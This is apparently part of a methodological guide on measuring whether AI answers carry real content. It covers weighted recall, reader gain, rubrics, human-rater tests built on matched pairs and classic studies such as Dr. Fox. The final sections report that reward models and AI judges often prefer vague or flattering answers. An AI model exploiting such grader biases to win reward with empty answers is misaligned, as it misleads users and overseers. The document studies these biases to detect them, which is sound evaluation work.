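Jafari and colleagues replace the vital label with a scale. An AI judge rates each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and add them, with adjustable weights, to get the fact's importance. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts an answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the reference facts. Here is a made-up example that gives relevance and salience half the weight each.

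| Reference fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deck's twisting drew energy from the wind | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| The deck had too little stiffness | 4 | 4 | 0.75 |
| A section of roadway fell at 11:02 a.m. | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |

An answer that gives only the time covers one of the three facts, so its ordinary recall is 33%, but its weighted recall is 0.25 / 2.00, or 12.5%. An answer that gives only the first fact has a weighted recall of 50%. If the judge follows the paper's instruction to count a fact only when the answer states or clearly implies it, the interplay answer scores 0 because it covers none of the facts, however many true sentences surround it.

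Jafari and colleagues tested six small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini, and concluded that models do much better on precision than on recall. But three of the six had higher recall than precision on LongFact, a set of questions across 38 topics. Precision on biographies was 6% to 14%, far below the figures that Min and colleagues found for the same 183 people. The retrieved pages probably omitted many true facts, which distorts recall as well. For a test set of a few hundred questions, it is safer to have people who know the subject write the reference facts.

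### Answers that are correct at different levels of detail

A short factual answer can be correct and still be less specific than the asker hoped. The actor Fiona Lewis was born in Westcliff-on-Sea, in Essex, in England, and all three places are correct answers to a question about where she was born. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, built a set of 12,452 questions called GRANOLA-EQ, with answers ordered from the most detailed to the least. An answer is accurate if it matches any level. Its informativeness depends on the most detailed level i that it matches:

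informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1)), or 0 if it matches none

The number λ sets how quickly an answer's score falls as it gets vaguer. With λ = 0.7, "Westcliff-on-Sea" scores 1, "Essex" scores 0.50 and "England" scores 0.25.

"Earth" is a true answer to "Where was [X] born?", but Yona and colleagues class it as trivial because anyone could give it without seeing the name. This test is useful for detecting contentless answers in general. In a sample of their own answer lists, 6% of the examples failed it, including one that gave "a music label" as the answer to which music label represents a singer.

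Models often give more detail than they can get right. When asked for the economist Mark Bils's date of birth, ChatGPT gave three different days in three attempts, but the year was 1958 each time, which was correct. Yona and colleagues proposed sampling several answers and having a model state what the answers have in common, or say "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. They tested this on a medium-sized version of PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, which normally got 50% of the questions wrong. Both this method and prompts that allowed "I don't know" cut that to between 35% and 37%. With the prompts, the model abstained on about 20% of questions and gave correct but less detailed answers on 5%. With the new method, it abstained on 7% and gave correct but less detailed answers on 20%. The new method is clearly better for someone who can use a less detailed answer, such as a year or a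 region.

The value of λ determines whether a less detailed answer is the better choice. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of getting a full date right and a 95% chance of getting the year right, and the year is the second level. With λ = 0.7, the full date has an expected score of 0.40 and the year has 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.47, so the model should give the year. With λ = 1.5, the year's expected score drops to 0.21, so the model should give the full date. The right λ depends on what the asker needs, since a year is enough to place an economist in a generation but not to fill in a form that asks for the full date.

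A wrong answer and "I don't know" both get 0 for informativeness, so a model graded on that score alone would always guess. A report therefore has to include accuracy as well. It also has to include the number of abstentions, because Yona and colleagues calculate accuracy only on the questions a model answers. They also warn that vague answers are easier to guess. For example, a model may give "Russia" as a person's birthplace just because the name sounds Russian.

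### Testing whether a reader is better off

Dates and places have natural levels of detail, but most explanations do not. A more general test is whether people make better predictions after reading an answer. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a reader who reads a text, later meets a related question, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. They score the forecast by the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

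Subtracting the reader's score from before they read the text shows how much the text contributed:

reader gain = ln(probability of the correct answer after reading) − ln(probability before reading)

The expected gain is the average gain over many readers and questions. Suppose a reader begins with a 20% probability that flutter destroyed the bridge, 60% for resonance, 10% for bad steel and 10% for an overloaded roadway. If the flutter answer raises the probability of flutter to 90%, the gain is ln(0.90 / 0.20), or 1.50 nats. The answer "random action of turbulent wind" rules out steel and overloading, which raises flutter to 25%, a gain of 0.22. After the interplay answer, flutter stays at 20%, so the gain is 0. The resonance answer might lower flutter to 3%, a loss of 1.90.

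Reader gain also separates useful hedges from evasive ones. Suppose that, on each of a series of questions, a reader is evenly split between two causes, and a model names one of them and is right 80% of the time. The table gives the expected gain for three ways of wording the model's answers, using the logarithmic rule and the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome.

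| Wording | Reader's probability for the named cause | Logarithmic gain | Brier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm about 80% sure it was this one" | 80% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| The cause, stated as a fact | 99% | −0.24 | 0.05 |
| "Either may have played some role" | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The honest hedge scores best under both rules, as it must if the rules are proper. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that evasion scores better than the flat statement, while the Brier score ranks those two the other way round. Anyone who reports reader gain should choose a rule based on how much harm a confident mistake would do, and say which one they used.

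Band and colleagues used the logarithmic score to train Llama 2 7B, a small 2023 model. They first taught it to attach a confidence to its claims, based on how often each claim appeared when the model wrote about the same topic many times. They then rewarded it for paragraphs that helped a simulated reader make good forecasts. The resulting model was about as accurate as a version trained only to be correct, or more accurate, and its readers' confidence matched how often they were right much more closely. This held for both human and simulated readers.

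The researchers also tested their models on writing biographies, a task the models had not been trained on, and scored the results claim by claim. To their surprise, even the first-stage version was more accurate than the one trained to be correct. They think this was because the first-stage version made more claims that were less precise but still true. One sample biography describes it as "certain" that the racing-car designer Rory Byrne "has had a profound impact on the development of Formula 1 cars". Claim-level accuracy gives that sentence full credit, though it would not help anyone forecast where Byrne had worked.

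Good calibration does not make an answer informative either. As Band and colleagues point out, a model that gave every answer the same confidence would be perfectly calibrated if that confidence equalled its average accuracy, but its confidences would be useless.

The hardest part of a reader test is finding a reader who doesn't already know the answer. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they knew, but few people can do that completely, and an AI reader may have learned the cause of the collapse in training. Choosing obscure or recent subjects reduces the problem. It is also best to write the forecasting questions before seeing any answers, and to use separate groups for the forecasts before and after reading, so that nobody sticks to an earlier guess.

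A test can measure readers' choices instead of probabilities. For instance, readers could play an engineer who has money for one job on a similar bridge and must choose between testing the steel and stiffening the deck. More of them should choose to stiffen the deck after reading the flutter answer, but the interplay answer should barely change their choices.

### Scoring answers with an expert's checklist

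Reader tests are slow, so most large evaluations of open-ended answers rely on written criteria. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain and gives points for each item. It can also take points away for faults. This one, for the bridge question, is invented:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that the deck's twisting drew energy from the wind | +5 |
| Says that the deck had too little stiffness | +3 |
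| Gives resonance as the cause | −5 |
| Adds a caveat that reports no real uncertainty | −2 |

The flutter answer scores all 8 points and the interplay answer scores 0. A version of the interplay answer that said various factors "may" have contributed would score −2. Trivial claims earn no points, however many there are. "I don't know" also scores 0, so abstentions again need a separate count. The grader has to know what is in dispute to apply the last criterion, or answers will lose points for honest hedges.

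The best-known rubrics of this kind are in HealthBench, OpenAI's set of evaluations for health conversations. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians wrote the rubrics, which assess completeness as well as accuracy, safety, communication, awareness of context and whether the model tells people to seek care when they need it. OpenAI also says a good answer explains uncertainty without overstating confidence.

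A newer version, HealthBench Professional, covers clinicians' own work. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) had physicians in matching specialties answer all of its tasks, with unlimited time and web access. The best system, GPT-5.4 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored higher than the physicians. By July 2026, the top score on LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* leaderboard was 60.5, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The best models therefore still miss many of the available points, though the physicians' lower score suggests that some criteria require more than a good doctor would normally write.

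A long answer has more chances to meet a criterion, which could encourage padding, so the leaderboard ranks models by a score adjusted for length. LLM Reference lists two HealthBench results from the documentation for the GPT-5.6 preview. One has a raw score of 58.7 with answers averaging 2,285 characters, and the other has 55.4 with answers averaging 1,930 characters. The adjusted scores are 57.0 and 55.8, so adjusting for length narrows the gap by nearly two-thirds.

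An overall HealthBench score combines completeness with safety, tone and everything else in the rubrics, so it does not measure how many answers were empty. A team can find contentless answers by calculating a separate score from the criteria that require particular content, and reading the answers that meet none of them.

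## Testing whether human raters mark empty answers down

Unlike graders with a rubric, the people whose choices train reward models often have no list of what a good answer must contain. They read two answers and pick one. If they don't mark empty answers down, the reward model can learn not to either. A team can check for this by giving raters pairs in which one answer is known to be empty.

### Building the pairs

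A matched pair is two answers to one question that differ, as far as possible, only in the feature under test, which here is content. Someone who knows the subject writes both answers, and two graders confirm with the codebook that one scores 2 and the other 0. These invented answers explain why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Informative | "The deck began to twist in the wind, and its own twisting drew in more energy until the bridge broke." |
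| Contentless | "The bridge came down because several features of its design and surroundings acted together in a complex and damaging way." |
| Specific but wrong | "Gusts struck the deck in time with its natural frequency, and the resonance grew until the bridge shook itself apart." |

The correct, wrong and contentless answers are each a single 20-word sentence, in plain language and without hedges. The wrong answer is a control. If raters prefer it to the contentless answer as often as they prefer the correct answer to the contentless one, they are rewarding detail and can't tell whether it is true.

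Tone needs balancing as carefully as length. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues (2023) generated answers at different levels of assertiveness. Annotators preferred the more assertive ones, and assertiveness also skewed their judgements of the answers' errors. A contentless answer can be as assertive as any other, so this bias could help it. The interplay answer states flatly that the causes were complex, while "torsional flutter probably brought the bridge down" expresses some doubt, and raters could mark it down for that.

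Difficult wording can also impress people, including experts. In *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, Armstrong (1980) simplified the wording of the conclusions of four management papers without changing the content. He asked 32 business-school academics, most of whom had published in refereed journals, to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7. The original passages averaged 4.1 and the simplified ones 3.3. Some of that gap could come from clumsy rewriting, but Armstrong also made two of the passages harder to read, and both hard versions scored 0.4 points above the easy ones. The sample was small, but the result is a good reason to keep jargon out of both answers in a pair, or to put the same amount in each.

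### Running the test

Raters should see the two answers in random order, without the name of the model or company that produced them. Mixing the planted pairs with ordinary ones makes the purpose harder to guess. Researchers should also ask raters at the end what they thought the study was about. When Armstrong asked, 16% of his respondents guessed correctly.

Raters in one group say only which answer they prefer. Raters in a second group read one answer at a time and, once it is hidden, write down what they learned from it about the cause. A grader compares these notes with a reference answer. The groups must be separate because people who have just written down what they learned will look for content in the next answer they read.

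If the first group prefers contentless answers while the second writes "nothing, really", people notice the emptiness but don't mark the answer down for it, and changing the rating question might be enough. If the second group's notes treat the phrase "complex and damaging way" as an explanation, people have missed the emptiness, and a new question alone is unlikely to help.

Experts and lay raters should each do both tasks. An expert can spot the missing mechanism immediately, while a lay rater has to infer that something is missing. But experts can also fill the gap from memory without noticing.

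### How many pairs are enough

The result is a skew rate, the share of matched pairs in which a grader prefers the answer with the suspect feature, which here is a lack of content. Raters who don't care about content should have a skew rate of about 50%. A rate of 65% would mean they favour empty answers, and a rate of 35% would mean they penalise them.

The number of pairs needed to distinguish a true rate p from 50% is approximately

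n = (1.960 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The value 1.960 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| True skew rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% or 45% | 783 |
| 60% or 40% | 194 |
| 65% or 35% | 85 |
| 70% or 30% | 47 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of pairs needed when samples are small, so 100 pairs is safer for a rate of 65%. With 100 pairs, an exact test detects a preference only if at least 61 choices go in one direction, which will happen about 83% of the time if the true rate is 65%. Detecting the same gap between two groups takes more judgements, about 170 from each group if experts choose the contentless answer 50% of the time and lay raters choose it 65% of the time.

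These figures assume that every judgement is independent, but one person's choices tend to be similar. If each rater judges m pairs and the correlation between their choices is r, the number of judgements has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten pairs each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 85 judgements become 162 and the team needs 17 raters instead of nine. Having many people judge the same few pairs doesn't solve this, because the result could depend on the quirks of those questions.

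### The Dr. Fox lecture

The best-known test of whether an audience notices empty content took place in 1973, when Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to play "Dr. Myron L. Fox", supposedly an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He lectured on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education" to 55 social workers, psychologists, psychiatrists, educators and administrators over three sessions, each with an hour-long talk and a half-hour discussion. By Armstrong's account, the lecture consisted of double talk, contradictions, irrelevant humour and references to unrelated topics, and nobody realised that it was nonsense.

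Every rater said that the speaker had stimulated their thinking, and 90% said that his material was well organised, according to the magazine *Significance*. A forum thread, *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, quotes a written comment from one listener, who complained that Dr. Fox had left out the last few phrases, which would have tied his ideas together. This listener noticed a gap but assumed that the speaker could have filled it.

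On the questionnaire, the audience judged whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, used enough examples and presented his material in an interesting way. An actor can do all of this without making sense. The researchers described the result as an illusion of having learned, but they had not asked audience members whether they had learned anything. Ware, one of the researchers, pointed this out a year later in a better experiment with Reed Williams.

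*An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974) used the same actor but replaced the nonsense with six videotaped lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The lecture had three versions, containing 26, 14 or 4 substantive points. Filler, such as unrelated stories and talk about what "was going to be covered", replaced the missing points. The actor delivered each version once with enthusiasm and humour and once without. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated it on 18 items and took a 26-question test. The table gives the average scores.

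| Delivery | Measure | 26 points | 14 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | Rating | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Lively | Test score | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | Rating | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| Flat | Test score | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was flat, students rated the fullest lecture well above the 14-point version. When it was lively, ratings did not differ significantly across the three levels of content, although students scored lower on the test after lectures with less content. But the study was too small to show that lively delivery eliminated the penalty. With about 35 students in a group, the 4.1-point gap in ratings between the fullest and emptiest lively lectures is compatible with anything from a small preference for the empty one to a penalty of more than ten points.

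Lively delivery also raised test scores. Students who watched the lively lecture that covered four points scored the same on average as those who watched the flat lecture that covered 26. Ware and Williams could not tell whether students who watched lively lectures had learned more or just tried harder on the test. Either way, the high ratings these students gave were not simply a mistake.

### Liking an answer and learning from it

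Later studies suggest that motivation matters. *The Dr. Fox Effect*, by the mathematician Gordon Knight, describes a 1976 follow-up by Williams and Ware in which some students knew before the lecture that they would be tested and others found out only afterwards. When the delivery was lively, students' total satisfaction still did not reflect the lecture's content.

A total rating can hide differences between the qualities being rated, though. In *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, Marsh and Ware (1981) reanalysed data from two Dr. Fox studies and separated the ratings into five factors. When the incentive was most like that of a real class, lively delivery affected only the ratings of the instructor's enthusiasm, and content affected the ratings of the instructor's knowledge. Those students could tell delivery from content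 when they rated separate qualities. When students had no incentive to learn, delivery had a greater effect than content on all five factors.

In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed students the original footage, and the students again gave the lecture good ratings. *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014) reports that the ratings stayed favourable when the researchers dropped the speaker's impressive introduction, reversed the wording of the questions, and warned students about the tendency to agree with any statement. They stayed favourable even in a class that had studied game theory. But when Peer and Babad asked students whether they had learned anything, which the original study had not asked, almost all said no.

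This result undermines the claim that Dr. Fox deceived his audience into believing they had learned something. It should also worry anyone who collects preferences, because people can know that a lecture taught them nothing and still rate it highly. *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists Peer and Babad's study as the only replication of the 1973 experiment and records the outcome as "mixed".

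People can be wrong about whether they learned something, so asking them is not a complete solution either. The University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Did I actually learn something* summarises a 2019 experiment by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues in an introductory physics course. Students in active classes scored higher on objective tests than students in traditional lectures, but felt they had learned less. *Beyond the Lecture*, a University of Bergen seminar announcement, attributes this to students mistaking the ease of listening to a polished lecture for learning.

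These findings are compatible if complete nonsense is easier to recognise than a smooth explanation that teaches slightly less than it seems to. A contentless answer is probably between the two in difficulty, because every sentence in it makes sense. The second group in the rating test should therefore write down what they learned, not just whether they learned anything.

### Statements that fit everyone

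A contentless answer fits almost any question of its kind, much as a horoscope fits almost any reader. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Bertram Forer gave 39 psychology students a personality test and, a week later, gave each a typed sketch with their name on it. Every sketch had the same 13 statements, mostly from a newsstand astrology book, such as "Security is one of your major goals in life."

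Students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. The average was 4.26, and only five students gave it less than 4. The students then marked each of the 13 statements true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 on average.

The students rated the sketch more generously overall than their item-by-item marks justified. Sixteen gave it a perfect 5, but only two accepted every statement, so at least 14 gave a perfect rating to a sketch containing something they did not accept. They gave the overall rating first, so some may have had doubts only later. The students' ratings of the personality test itself were not significantly related to the number of statements they accepted. The student most critical of the sketch accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4.

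Forer concluded that overall evaluations are more likely to mislead than judgements of specific statements. This is a reason for raters of model answers to mark what each part contributes before giving an overall verdict. But judging each statement would not have been enough in Forer's study, because most of the statements were true of most of the students. The students needed to see their sketch beside a classmate's, which would have shown them at once that it wasn't specific to them. When Forer read out the first item and every hand went up, the class burst out laughing.

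The same comparison would work with model answers. If a model gives nearly the same explanation for a bridge collapse, a bank failure and a poor harvest, a rater who sees all three answers will recognise the explanation as generic much sooner than one who sees only the answer about the bridge.

People can also mistake vagueness for depth. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) had 280 students rate the profundity of ten sentences that websites had assembled from random buzzwords, such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very), the average rating was 2.6, and every sentence averaged significantly above 2 ("somewhat profound").

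The students who did better on reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers gave lower ratings (a correlation of −0.33), as did those with larger vocabularies (−0.37). Two groups of raters could therefore produce quite different skew rates on the same pairs.

The instructions may have raised the ratings. They described the study as being about "how people experience the profound" and asked students to think about what each sentence might mean, which implies that it means something. Rating forms for model answers can contain a similar assumption, as when they ask "How helpful was this explanation?" about an answer that may not explain anything.

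### Answers to a different question

Some contentless answers contain plenty of facts, but not the ones the asker needs. An answer reporting that a section of roadway fell at 11:02 a.m. is an example. *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) studied how often people notice when a speaker answers the wrong question.

In one experiment, 333 people watched a four-minute mock political debate. All of them heard one speaker give the same answer about universal health care, but some had heard the moderator ask about health care and others about illegal drug use. Afterwards, viewers picked the question they had heard from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

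Of the viewers with no special instructions, 88% remembered the question when it was about health care, but only 39% did when it was about drugs. Many of the rest misremembered the drugs question as being about health care, the topic of the answer. Among viewers told to consider whether they liked the speakers, 25% remembered the drugs question, compared with 69% of those told to check whether the speakers answered the questions.

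When 48 other people read the answer, 94% matched it to health care, so the answer was not confusing. In another experiment, the researchers kept the question on the screen while the speaker answered, and recall of the drugs question rose from 39% to 88%. People who rate model answers normally have the question in front of them, but a long answer can push it off the top of the screen, so the rating page should keep the question in view.

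People may recognise a dodge and still not mind it. In the second experiment, 243 people heard the same answer after a question about health care, drugs or the War on Terror, and rated the speaker from 1 to 6 on qualities such as honesty and ability. The speaker averaged 3.46 when the question was about health care, which the answer addressed, 3.28 when it was about drugs (the close dodge) and 2.75 when it was about the War on Terror (the obvious dodge). Only the obvious dodge lowered the rating significantly. Among people who heard it, those who remembered the question tended to rate the speaker lower (a correlation of −0.49). Among people who heard the close dodge, remembering the question was not associated with a lower rating (0.08).

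Fluency mattered more than relevance in the third experiment. A speaker who answered the question he was asked, but with pauses and "um"s, scored 2.78, while one who smoothly gave his health-care speech in response to the question about drugs scored 3.24. Language models rarely stumble, so raters can't use poor delivery as a warning that an answer lacks substance.

The participants in these experiments may have been so forgiving because they were judging people. Someone rating two anonymous answers has less reason to consider whether they like the speaker. But a friendly, confident chatbot may invite the same kind of judgement, and it takes little effort to instruct raters to check whether the answer addresses the question.

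### Padding and detail at the same length

Few studies have had ordinary users compare vague and informative chatbot answers of equal length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports expert judgements of vague answers, but experts are not typical users. The closest recent evidence on lay raters comes from image descriptions.

In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) took 5,000 photographs with short descriptions written by people and had GPT-4o-mini lengthen one description of each photograph in two ways. The verbose version restated the description in more words without adding information, and the composite version combined details from five human descriptions of the same photograph. One original was "There are three girls playing a video game together." The verbose version began "In the current situation, there are a total of three girls", while the composite included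 the details that the girls were young, sat next to each other and used Nintendo Wii wheels.

Thirty people recruited online in the US, the UK and Canada each saw 30 pictures. For each picture, they chose which of two descriptions they would rather receive if they couldn't see it. They preferred composite descriptions to verbose ones of similar length (a coefficient of −1.40 for verbose against composite in a logistic regression, p < 0.001), and also preferred them to the originals. Neither the rarity of the words nor a standard readability score explained the choices.

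In a second study with the same design, Kapur and colleagues asked people which description was more specific about the picture. People again chose the composite over the verbose version. The descriptions they judged more specific also tended to be the ones people in the first study had preferred, so people did tend to prefer descriptions with more content here.

The researchers also checked the descriptions with software that scores how well a text fits an image. It scored each description against all 5,000 pictures and found where the correct picture ranked, much like the test that matches answers to questions. A rank of 1 means that the description fits its own picture better than any other picture.

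| Description | Average rank of the correct picture |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's own description of the picture | 7.9 |
| Composite | 12.2 |
| Original | 26.8 |
| Verbose | 34.2 |

The verbose descriptions ranked slightly below the much shorter originals. The researchers suspect that the scoring software's training data included the originals, which would have favoured them. That can't explain why the composites ranked above the verbose versions, since GPT-4o-mini wrote both.

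When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter and slightly more specific. When they instead set a limit of 200 characters, the descriptions were less specific than the concise ones, even after adjusting for length. An evaluator who wants raters to see answers of equal length should therefore avoid a strict character limit, which could remove content from one answer and only padding from the other.

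The preference result is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Kapur and colleagues warned participants that a long description might contain less information than a short one, and told them to take this into account. They added the warning because raters often judge by length to save effort. The study therefore shows that people can penalise padding when told to look for it, but not how often they do so unprompted.

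Participants could also see the picture, so they could check each detail of a description against it and notice what was left out. Someone reading about a bridge collapse has no such reference. The software also had access to the pictures. When the researchers made one detail false in each of 37 accurate descriptions, the average rank worsened from 17 to 31 because the false details did not match the pictures.

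The padding was also clumsy. One description of a man eating a hot dog included a definition of a hot dog. People may have disliked the style as much as the lack of information, and current models' contentless answers are usually smoother. The analysis also treated each person's choices as independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests. An effect this large would probably remain significant after correcting for this.

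### Raters as survey respondents

Paid raters are in much the same position as survey respondents, so Krosnick's three conditions for satisficing (a difficult task, low ability and low motivation) apply directly to them. Raters who don't know the subject find it hard to notice missing content. They can more easily judge whether an answer is polite, well organised and free of obvious mistakes, and a contentless answer can be all three.

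Working quickly makes raters more likely to miss an empty answer. Kapur and colleagues' participants took about ten minutes to judge 30 pairs, or 20 seconds a pair. That may be enough to compare two short descriptions of a picture the rater can see. Shaib and colleagues' copy-editors spent several minutes on each short answer, though they also had to highlight faults. A time limit that suits image descriptions could leave a rater too little time to notice a missing explanation.

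The effect of pay depends on what raters are paid for. At 8 cents a pair, a rater who spends 10 seconds on each pair earns $28.80 an hour, while one who spends a minute earns $4.80. Doubling the fee doubles both amounts, so rushing still pays best. Hourly pay removes that incentive, and a bonus for correct choices on planted pairs gives raters a reason to look for content. Marsh and Ware's data on students who had an incentive to learn suggest that a bonus could work, though it is not the same as an upcoming exam.

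Requiring raters to justify their preferences might make them favour empty answers. Krosnick describes strong satisficing as choosing a response that is easy to select and to defend, and a rater who must explain a preference may pick the bland answer because "balanced and accurate" is an easy defence. It is better to ask for evidence of content, for instance by having raters copy out the words that answer the question, because a rater who prefers the contentless answer about the bridge will have trouble finding any.

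Attention checks help less than they seem to, because a rater can read carefully and still be satisfied with an answer that says nothing. In Pennycook and colleagues' study, 35.4% of the students failed an attention check, but excluding those students gave similar results.

### When raters penalise emptiness

Raters are most likely to mark an empty answer down when they can see what is missing, when the instructions direct them to content, and when they have a reason to care about content. A picture, a reference answer or a more informative answer beside the empty one can show them what is missing. They are least likely to mark it down when they give one overall score to a fluent answer on an unfamiliar subject. Most of this evidence comes from lectures, speeches and pictures, so a team should check that the pattern holds for its own raters and its own model's answers.

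A team can test why raters fail to mark empty answers down by giving the same matched pairs to different raters under different conditions. In an invented example, the skew rate is 55% on the usual rating page, 48% when raters are told to check whether each answer addresses the question, and 20% when they also see a reference answer. The instruction alone made little difference, so these raters mainly lacked knowledge, and the team should pay for reference answers or for raters who know the subject. If the instruction alone had reduced the rate to 20%, changing the rating page would have been enough.

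## Testing reward models and AI judges for a preference for vagueness

Reward models and AI judges can grade thousands of matched pairs in an afternoon, so measuring their skew rate takes much less time than measuring that of human raters. Writing the pairs is the slow part. Researchers often have a language model write them, but a model that rewrites an answer to make it vaguer usually changes other things as well.

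### Rewriting an answer twice

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by having GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice. GPT-4o first answered a question normally, then rewrote its answer to be more general, touching on many aspects of the subject without explaining any of them. It then rewrote the vague version to be precise and concrete, at about the same length. The researchers compared only the two rewrites.

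They did this because rewriting leaves traces. GPT-4o might swap a plain phrase for a grander one or drop an aside, and a grader that responded to those changes would seem to be responding to vagueness. If both versions come from the rewriter, most of the traces should cancel out. The procedure is known as RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. Here is an invented example:

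| Step | Answer |
|---|---|
| Original | "The wind made the deck twist, and the twisting fed on the wind until the bridge gave way." |
| Vague rewrite | "The collapse involved aerodynamics, structural design, materials and site conditions, all of which engineers have since studied closely." |
| Rewritten back | "The collapse was mainly aerodynamic: the deck's own twisting drew energy from the wind until the roadway broke." |

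The two rewritten answers have 18 words each and the same rather formal tone, which the original lacks.

The traces don't cancel perfectly, since one version has been rewritten once and the other twice. The second rewrite also starts from the vague version, so GPT-4o has to supply the mechanism again and may invent one. Teams using this method should check the facts in the specific versions, because otherwise a grader that rightly marks down invented detail will appear to prefer vagueness.

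### Skew and miscalibration on ten pairs

For each pair i, let dᵢ be the reward model's score for the vague answer minus its score for the specific one. Let hᵢ be 1 if most people preferred the vague answer and 0 if they preferred the specific one. With N pairs,

skew rate = (1/N) Σ I(dᵢ > 0)

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ | I(dᵢ > 0) − hᵢ |

where I(dᵢ > 0) is 1 if the vague answer scored higher and 0 otherwise. "Miscalibration" usually refers to confidence that doesn't match accuracy, but here it is simply the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree. The scores below are made up.

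| Pair | Specific answer | Vague answer | Difference | Model prefers | People prefer | Disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 4.0 | +0.9 | Vague | Vague | No |
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | +1.2 | Vague | Specific | Yes |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.2 | +0.2 | Vague | Specific | Yes |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.9 | +1.1 | Vague | Specific | Yes |
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.7 | +0.3 | Vague | Specific | Yes |
| 6 | 3.3 | 5.3 | +2.0 | Vague | Specific | Yes |
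| 7 | 4.1 | 3.5 | −0.6 | Specific | Vague | Yes |
| 8 | 5.6 | 3.2 | −2.4 | Specific | Specific | No |
| 9 | 2.7 | 2.2 | −0.5 | Specific | Specific | No |
| 10 | 4.9 | 3.4 | −1.5 | Specific | Specific | No |

The model prefers the vague answer in six of the ten pairs, so its skew rate is 60%. The human skew rate is 20%. The model and the humans disagree on six pairs, so the miscalibration rate is also 60%.

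Both rates are needed because a model can have the same skew rate as people while making different choices on individual pairs. If this model had preferred the vague answer only in pairs 9 and 10, its skew rate would have been 20%, the same as people's, but its choices would have differed from theirs on pairs 1, 7, 9 and 10.

Neither rate reflects the size of the differences. The formula that converts a score gap into a probability gives the vague answer in pair 3, which leads by 0.2, a 55% chance of being preferred, and the specific answer in pair 8, which leads by 2.4, a 92% chance. Across all ten pairs, the vague answers score only 0.07 higher on average. A report on a reward model should include this average, because training uses the scores themselves.

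### Results on research questions

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for a preference for vague answers with 100 questions about research on language technology. People had written 78 of them for an earlier dataset, and the researchers generated the other 22. They chose the subject because research questions call for detailed answers, so preferring vague ones would clearly be a fault.

The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs. On average, the reward models preferred the vague answer in about 61% of test pairs, and they disagreed with the human majority in more than half. Three AI judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also departed from human preferences across the features studied, which included vagueness, length, list formatting, jargon and flattery.

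People preferred the vague answer much less often, in very roughly 12% to 20% of pairs, judging from the paper's averages across the five features. In most of the disagreements, the reward model chose the vague answer and people chose the specific one. Random choices would have differed from people's in half the pairs, so these reward models were no better than chance at picking the answer people preferred. Always choosing the specific answer would have been wrong in only that same 12% to 20% of pairs.

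The evidence that reward models prefer vague answers is weaker. With about 100 questions, the 95% interval around 61% runs from roughly 51% to 71%, so the models may have almost no preference. Averaging over four models doesn't narrow the interval much, because they answered the same questions and were trained on the same data. But even a reward model with no preference would fail to discourage vague answers.

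Layout may explain part of the result if many of the vague answers were lists, as in the paper's sample pair. There, the vague answer is a list with headings such as "Data Utilization", while the specific answer is in paragraphs. In the separate test of formatting, the reward models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. A repeat of the vagueness test should give both answers the same layout.

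The sample answer also has a little content. It mentions that researchers evaluate clarifying questions with automated and human measures, which might earn it a 1 under the codebook. The study therefore measures how much graders tolerate broad, shallow answers, and they could treat completely empty ones differently.

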